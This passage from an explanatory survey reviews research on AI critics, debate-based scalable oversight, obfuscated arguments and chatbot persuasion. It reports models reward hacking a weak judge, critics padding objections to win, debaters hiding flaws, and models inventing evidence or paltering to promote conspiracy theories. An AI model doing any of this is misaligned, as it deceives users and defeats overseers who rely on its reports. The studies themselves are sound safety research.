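ACCoRD tests whether a model's own answers are consistent, but the councillor needed a model that would notice the inconsistency in her draft plan to fund free buses from ticket sales. No part of the index tests this directly. In LMCA, the model only has to judge an objection that someone else has already written. Cooper and colleagues have developed a way to test the critiques that models write, using a second model to rate them, but they haven't yet added it to the index.

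A model can be consistent without being a good critic. A model that gave every claim a probability of 50% would never break the rule about A and B, but it would be useless as a critic. Ocampo and colleagues ran each model three times and found that it changed its answer in fewer than 7.75% of cases, but even the best model agreed with people only about half the time. A good critic can also be inconsistent, since people with contradictory opinions are often quick to spot contradictions in other people's.

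*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) links the two abilities more closely by measuring how often a model's use of a concept agrees with its later evaluation of that use. A model that can't recognise its own misuse of a concept may well miss a user's. But a model that misuses a concept and then approves the result counts as consistent, so a high score doesn't rule out this problem.

Inconsistency is still a useful warning, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Inconsistency can also depend on the subject. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a test of several models on reworded moral dilemmas. When the dilemma set honesty against the consequences of telling the truth, the models' answers often conflicted, even though the lie and its effects were the same in each version. On some other dilemmas, their answers were largely consistent.

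A user would not discover this from a single conversation. *Position* (2026) makes the same point about sycophancy, which becomes visible only when someone compares several conversations. The earlier advice to compare a model's answers in two separate chats therefore applies here too.

### The Counterexample Game

Someone who gets a useful objection from a model will often fix the problem and ask for another. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied what happens over many rounds of this, using a test based on a game that philosophy students play. One player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition.

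Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "expert" and "to lie". One copy of a model then produced a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs, in runs of ten rounds. In a 50-round version, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random.

Some of the model's counterexamples were good. One definition called a game an activity done for fun, and the model described a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Everyone agreed that poker is still a game. A weaker counterexample was aimed at a definition that required neighbours to live in close proximity. The model offered a rural family whose nearest neighbour was two miles away, but the human raters rejected this because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

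Drucker, Mahowald (a linguist) and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of Opus 4.5's counterexamples, and Opus 4.5 judged the same ones. The humans accepted 32% on average and Opus accepted 60%. A person and Opus disagreed 108 times, and in 96 of those cases Opus was the one that accepted the counterexample.

The humans often disagreed with each other too. Any two of them agreed on between 57% and 78% of the cases, and Opus agreed with the majority on 68%. Opus was therefore about as good as another person at telling which counterexamples were better, but it was much more lenient. LMCA's correlation would not detect this leniency.

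In one case, the counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it, saying that make-believe without rules isn't a game. Opus accepted it, and one reason it gave was that developmental psychologists and game theorists call such play a game. The LMCA rubric gives no credit for an appeal to authority, though what people ordinarily call a game is at least relevant to defining the word.

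Opus approved too many weak objections here, much as the models in SoundnessBench approved too many weak proposals. Sycophancy towards the person who has the idea would explain approving weak proposals, but not approving weak objections. Models may tend to approve whatever text they are asked to judge. Opus had also written these counterexamples, so it may have favoured its own work. Either way, a user who asks a model whether an objection is good should expect to hear "yes" too often.

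The objections also got worse with repetition. In the 50-round version, the share that Opus judged valid fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, and many of the longer ones became lists of special cases. Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after the first two rounds, but its accuracy ratings did not improve after that. Their conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5.

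The share of valid objections may have fallen in the early rounds partly because the definitions had become more accurate, leaving less to object to. But it kept falling after the accuracy ratings levelled off. The models produced a counterexample every round whether or not they had found a real fault. When they hadn't, the next model revised the definition to fix a problem that didn't exist. Showing the models all the earlier rounds made no real difference.

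Some revisions undid earlier ones. In the definitions of "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, was added and removed about four times in each ten-round game. The same could happen to the councillor's plan if she changes it after every objection. She may add an exemption for commuters in one round and remove it two rounds later because the model's latest objection is that the exemption is unfair.

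The concepts themselves may be part of the difficulty. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nothing is common to everything we call a game. If he was right, no definition of "game" could survive every counterexample. Drucker and Mahowald didn't test people under the same conditions, so people might have got stuck too. Philosophers have improved some definitions through counterexamples, but over years rather than a few dozen quick exchanges.

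When Opus played alone, it judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid, 42–50% of those in the next two rounds, and only 17–30% from about the sixth round on. These figures are probably too high, since people accepted only about half as many counterexamples as Opus did. If that ratio holds in the later rounds, only about one counterexample in six to eleven would be sound, and a user would have to reject the others to benefit from it.

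## Debate experiments: two AIs argue and a person decides

Developers who train models need people to judge answers to questions that those people couldn't answer unaided, which is much the same problem a user has when sorting through a model's objections. Researchers call methods for judging such answers scalable oversight. In one such method, one AI gives an answer, a second attacks it, the first replies, and a person decides.

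### The proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game between two AIs. Both see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which AI gave the most true, useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, and developers would train both to win.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears every argument about Alaska and Bali, because each AI picks the point that most damages the other's case.

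The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI's best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show whether the claim holds for human judges.

They also proved a result about an idealised debate in which a fast computer program, H, replaces the judge. A fast program can solve problems in the class P by itself, and it can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, as anyone can check a completed sudoku. A judge who hears from only one AI can therefore handle problems in NP. When Bob can reply, Alice wins on a question *q* only if ∃x ∀y H(*q*, x, y) = 1, meaning that she has some statement x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob makes. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class covers everything a computer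 can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice says there are 80,000 primes below a million, which is too many. The judge can't count them, but can make Alice give a figure for each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

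### One AI or two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced "consultancy" as a comparison for debate, to test whether having an opponent helps. In consultancy, a judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The researchers meant this as a worst case of training on human preferences, where a model may learn to give wrong answers that sound right.

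Consultancy resembles an ordinary chat because the person hears from one source and nobody contradicts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise treats a conversation between a person and one model as a form of consultancy. But chat models, unlike the consultants in these experiments, don't argue for wrong answers half the time, so a chat user should do better than the experiments' judges.

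Michael and colleagues used hard questions about science fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters and consultants had read the story, but the judge had not. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In some sessions the arguers were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, and in others GPT-4 argued. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with GPT-4 Turbo and chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

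| Who argued | Who judged | Correct without help | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate made no difference with GPT-4 in 2023, probably because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for falsehoods. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Judges who made mistakes in human consultancies had usually failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

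Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the skill of the AIs and used a language model as the judge. The judge became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. So as models get better at arguing, relying on a single adviser that may be wrong becomes more dangerous, and hearing from an opponent becomes more useful.

Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored each judge as log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally assigned to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who immediately answers "50%" scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates but −1.24 after human consultancies. Judges in consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored better by answering "50%" without talking to the consultant,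 because confident mistakes and extra rounds greatly lowered their scores.

These results depend on the hidden story and the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tried nine tasks, including mathematics and science questions where the debaters had no hidden text. All the judges were language models. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But where there was no hidden text, judges who answered without help did about as well as those who saw a debate, or only slightly worse.

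They also examined "open consultancy", where the AI argues for the answer it thinks is correct, which is closer to an ordinary chat. The AI chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and the judges found it just as convincing when it was wrong. When a second AI argued against it, the judges caught many more of its errors, but also rejected some right answers they would otherwise have accepted.

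### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used judges who already had opinions on the subject, unlike the judges of the science fiction questions. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o cited sources in its arguments, and the judges could question it over three rounds.

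Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptics almost equally, by about seven points. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among judges with mainstream views but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Each person judged several claims, so the 896 sessions are weaker evidence than sessions with 896 different people would have been.

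In a newer and larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Each person judged only once, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

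That gain is significant, but the debate group happened to start below 50%, so random guessing on the second answer would also have improved its score. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 members, too few for its final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88%, but they could see verified quotations.

Language models were less reliable judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain. Carro and colleagues also cite a finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026) that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows a subject better than the model may therefore gain little from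 watching two copies of it argue.

Human judges also respond to things unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Tricks such as jargon, padding and fallacies moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

Outside an experiment, the judge often knows the AI's answer and expects it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this by telling 192 people that a model was correct most of the time. It was correct on 75% of the questions. Half of the people read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. This helped when the model was wrong but didn't improve accuracy overall, presumably because it also made people doubt some right answers.

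Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging early result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had found that people chatting with an unreliable assistant scored higher than the assistant and higher than they did unaided. A simpler explanation for the higher scores than people catching the assistant's mistakes is that they answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right, though longer conversations may have been about harder questions. Either way, the result is weak evidence that people can find a model's errors by questioning it.

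### Critics that look for flaws

A simpler approach is to have one model criticise, with no second AI to answer it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to find faults in summaries of short texts. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more faults than people working alone. However, the models could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to write a critique that explained why, and this gap didn't clearly close in larger models. A user who asks only for objections may therefore miss problems that the model could have detected in another way.

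OpenAI then built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the ratings. Because the raters knew what was wrong, they could tell a critique that found the bug from one that only sounded expert.

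CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On errors ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think better reviewers could have done better than CriticGPT.

The critic also invented bugs, and the researchers could not get rid of one problem without making the other worse. Their system wrote 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total of

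predicted rating + λ × number of problems listed.

Raising λ favours longer lists, which included more real bugs but also more false ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues admit they don't know the best setting.

Programmers who started from CriticGPT's list and edited it did better than either programmers or the model working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, mostly because they deleted comments. Like the authors who used PAT, they could check the model's objections, in their case by running the code and looking things up.

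McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second rater who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second raters without a critique. This comparison makes the critic look slightly better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had complained about, and some raters may have believed a false complaint. About three quarters of its complaints did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

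Newer AI critics are much stronger but still have some of the same traits. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, while the top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%, but GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were correct less often. AI reviews also overlapped much more than human reviews did, so asking a second model adds less than asking a second person.

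Developers can also use a critic while training another model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the Gemini model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers.

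That worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. A critic that is rewarded for convincing a judge will learn whatever convinces the judge, including wrong objections.

### Arguments nobody can untangle

In the argument about prime numbers, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the false count, but real opponents often won't know where the error is. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many steps, each so hard to assess that the opponent can't find the flawed one, even if both debaters know there is one. Bob then can't point to an error, and the judge sides with Alice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and credits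 it to Barnes, who reported in 2020 that it had arisen naturally in experiments. The problem threatens the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the liar only has to hide where the flaw is.

In a prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities to her claims, and she loses because she can't show that any of them is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without much more computing power than Alice.

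The drawback is that some honest arguments lose too. Suppose an argument has 20 independent steps, all of which must hold. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is 82% likely, but if each is 95% likely, it is only 36% likely. Bob can defeat the argument by claiming that every step is slightly less likely than Alice says, and Alice may be unable to prove him wrong about any of them. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. In code review, this could mean supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one.

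The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. The corrected theorem concerns idealised debaters, and it assumes consistent judgements that people may not be able to give.

### When the contestant is also the judge

The judges in these experiments were assessing an AI's answer and had no reason to prefer either side. Some earned a bonus or a place on a leaderboard for being right. The councillor who tests her bus plan on a chatbot is judging her own plan, and she wants it to succeed. She answers the objections herself and then decides, with nobody else there to disagree, whether her answers were good enough.

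The aim is also different. In the game Irving and colleagues describe, an AI that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, but the councillor should switch if she learns of something better.

Rahman and colleagues' consultancy results are the most similar to her situation, because they show what happened when a single AI agreed or disagreed with what a person already thought.

| The AI's position | Person's first answer | Sessions | Right at the end |
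|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the person | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Agreed with the person | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |
| Disagreed with the person | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Disagreed with the person | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |

When the AI agreed with people who were wrong, four out of five stayed wrong, as one would expect with a sycophantic chatbot. When it disagreed, it corrected three quarters of the people who were wrong, but also talked half of the people who were right out of their answer. Telling a model to attack an idea is therefore more useful to people who are often wrong. If people reacted the same way to criticism of their own ideas, someone who is right 30% of the time would end up right 67% of the time, while someone who is right 80% of the time would drop to 54%.

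Someone judging a debate about their own plan may well react differently. Debate corrected only a third of the people who started out at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, compared with about 60% of those who were less than 40% confident. A person who wrote the plan is probably more like the confident group, and has more to lose by giving in.

The accuracy figures for debate don't carry over to someone who asks a chatbot to argue both sides of a question, because they come from questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and from judges with no stake in the outcome. The theory doesn't carry over either, since it assumes debaters that were rewarded in training for beating each other. A chatbot that argues both sides on request hasn't been trained this way, and may argue weakly for the side the user seems to dislike. Theoretical work on debate also usually defines the human's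 judgement of the last small step as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops that assumption and accounts for both how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

Other findings depend less on who owns the idea. Evidence that the councillor can verify should help her for the same reason that genuine quotations helped the judges. She should also expect a longer list of objections to contain more false ones. She shouldn't decide as soon as she reads the first good objection. In a quarter of the human debates where Michael and colleagues' judges chose wrongly, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

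She could also ask a colleague with no interest in the plan to read the objections and her replies and decide which side had the better case. Several colleagues deciding separately would be better. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting groups discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

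## Chatbots that change people's beliefs, from conspiracy theories to politics

In the debate experiments, people heard arguments and picked an answer. Other researchers have studied how much a single chatbot can change people's beliefs, including firmly held ones, when it is used to persuade them. Their results matter to anyone who tests ideas on an AI, because a model that can persuade people to give up a false belief may also be able to persuade them to adopt one.

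### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Many psychologists have argued that people believe in conspiracy theories because the beliefs meet a need, such as the need for certainty or control, so evidence can't shift them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence.

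The researchers built a chatbot, DebunkBot, on GPT-4 Turbo. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model condensed the theory into a short statement, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, tailoring its arguments to the participant's reasons. The conversation took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

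In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3% respectively. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. Belief fell less, by about six points out of 100, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

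These figures come from the 2024 manuscript, which contained errors. In June 2026 the journal *Science* published a formal warning about the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, adds that a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The corrected data still show the drop of about 20% and its persistence for two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

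Later experiments tested why the conversations work. *Just the facts* describes eight versions of the chat, tried on 1,297 people. Belief still fell when the researchers told people the AI would try to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, and when the AI gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence. The source of the evidence seems to matter less. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the chats also worked on people who thought the AI was human.

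*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. One chatbot tailored information to each person's claims, and another tailored arguments to each person's values. Both lowered confidence in the claims by similar amounts. The firmest believers' confidence changed most, though people who first give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time anyway.

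A method that relies on evidence should work less well when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, running experiments within days of two attacks, the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both experiments, the debunking chat lowered belief by about seven points more than a chat about another topic, roughly half the effect on older theories. It also lowered belief by about six points more than a written list of the known facts.

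After the attack on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The model's replies relied less on facts than they do with older theories, and more on warnings against drawing conclusions early and questions about what evidence would change people's minds. These replies lowered belief in a plot without raising trust in the official explanation, which seems appropriate when no clear official explanation exists.

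The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, police found another gunman on Trump's property. People who had done the debunking chat had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the chat had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was about three points lower among those who had done it.

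### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuading someone with reasons means giving them considerations that bear on whether a belief is true, and leaving them able to weigh those considerations. Manipulation gets around the person's judgement, for example by inventing evidence, withholding a fact that would change their mind, or influencing them without their noticing. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes the democratic ideal as people yielding to the "unforced force of the better argument", and adds that this works only if they can get reliable information about many positions.

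Whether someone has been manipulated doesn't depend on whether the conclusion they reach is true. If a chatbot used forged documents to talk someone out of believing the moon landing was faked, it would have manipulated them into a correct belief. A friend who passes on a mistake in good faith gives the listener a false belief without manipulating them.

DebunkBot does fairly well in this comparison. Its effect depended on counterevidence, and people changed their minds even when they knew the AI was trying to persuade them. But they had only a few minutes, and while they could judge how strongly the model's evidence counted against their theory, they mostly had to trust that the evidence was real.

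### Talking people into one

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then had models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly chose which side the model would argue. A fact-checking model classified about nine in ten of these theories as false.

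The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments. In the fourth, they used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
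|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, most of the models could increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as they could reduce it. One participant started 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

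The truth had some advantages that don't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The false beliefs were also easy to correct. In a second chat after each misleading conversation, participants learned that the AI had deceived them and saw its false claims rebutted. In the first experiment, this left them about six points less confident in the theory than when they started, and the participant who feared the aircraft dropped to 10%. Outside a study, though, people don't get this kind of correction right after a chatbot misleads them.

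The participants didn't notice much wrong. In the first two experiments, they thought the model arguing for the theory had better arguments and more new information than the model arguing against it, and they rated the two equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues conclude that people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, so anything that looks like a fact can persuade them. A chatbot's conversational style may add to the problem. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that a more conversational chatbot made people more trusting even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong".

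Inventing evidence is manipulation by the definition above, even though it looked like persuasion by reasons to the people in these conversations. So people can't rely on how good a chatbot's reasons seemed to judge whether it manipulated them.

The third experiment shows that checking each claim may not be enough either. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect by about two thirds, partly because in some conversations the model set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But when it did argue for the theory, it still persuaded people somewhat, using mostly true claims. Researchers call misleading people with true statements paltering. For example, a model could truthfully say that NASA lost its original recordings of the first moon landing and leave out that television networks kept copies.

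When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it complied in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the other three companies whose models were tested had not.

Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were swayed more by the model, whether it corrected or misled them, while frequent AI users were swayed less.

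### Political opinions

Many political disputes involve values as well as facts, so a fact-checker can't always class one side as false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied these disputes on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. On average, these conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. Many participants may have shifted a little without crossing the middle of the scale, so this figure isn't the percentage who changed sides.

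Giving the models personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their view, made them less than half a point more persuasive. This was a test of the worry that AI will persuade voters by tailoring messages to each person's profile. The effect may have been small because any model can already respond to what a person says during the conversation. Larger models, trained with ten times as much computing power, were about 1.6 points more persuasive.

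How developers refined a model after its initial training could matter even more. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were about the same size. The researchers also trained a reward model on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

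The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions, each based on a different theory of persuasion. Telling the model to give people lots of facts and evidence worked best, 27% better than just telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each additional factual claim in a conversation.

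The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Across all the models, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When instructed to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. If the councillor asked for a case against free buses and got 25 claims at that accuracy, nine or ten would be wrong.

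Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims may not be persuading people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model instructed to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones. That makes the case harder to classify than the invented evidence for conspiracy theories, because nobody needs to intend a lie. Still, when developers select replies only for their effect on opinion, they give accuracy no weight, and the person judging the argument receives bad evidence all the same. In practice this is closer to manipulation than to persuasion by reasons, even when most of the claims are true.

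In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the method in experiments on the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted preferences more than political advertisements typically do, and about a third of the shift remained more than a month later. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), the models spread "uneven inaccuracies" even though they were explicitly told to stay truthful. Telling a model to be truthful therefore doesn't guarantee that it will argue accurately for both candidates.

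### Influence without an argument

In all these studies, people knew which way the AI was arguing, but a writing assistant can influence someone who thinks it is only helping them finish a sentence.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested continuations whenever they paused, which the researchers had secretly set up to favour one side. The assistant's model, GPT-3, tended to drift towards the writer's own opinion, so the software inserted hidden text restating the assigned view just before the writer's latest sentence.

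People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's side. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the suggestions, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's view. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

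Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, including 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them and only 10% of those whose assistant agreed. Like flattery, this bias is harder to spot when it confirms what people already think.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested the same idea on other social issues with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in a journal in March 2026. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-written arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

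One explanation for why half a sentence does more than a complete argument is that people come to believe what they find themselves writing. Another comes from *Reactive Writers* (2026), which describes how writers with an assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones on the screen. They may judge each suggestion sensibly and still never think of the objection they would have come up with alone. This would also fit Jakesch and colleagues' finding that the assistant's influence appeared in the first sentence and didn't build up, as one might expect it to if its arguments were gradually persuading people.

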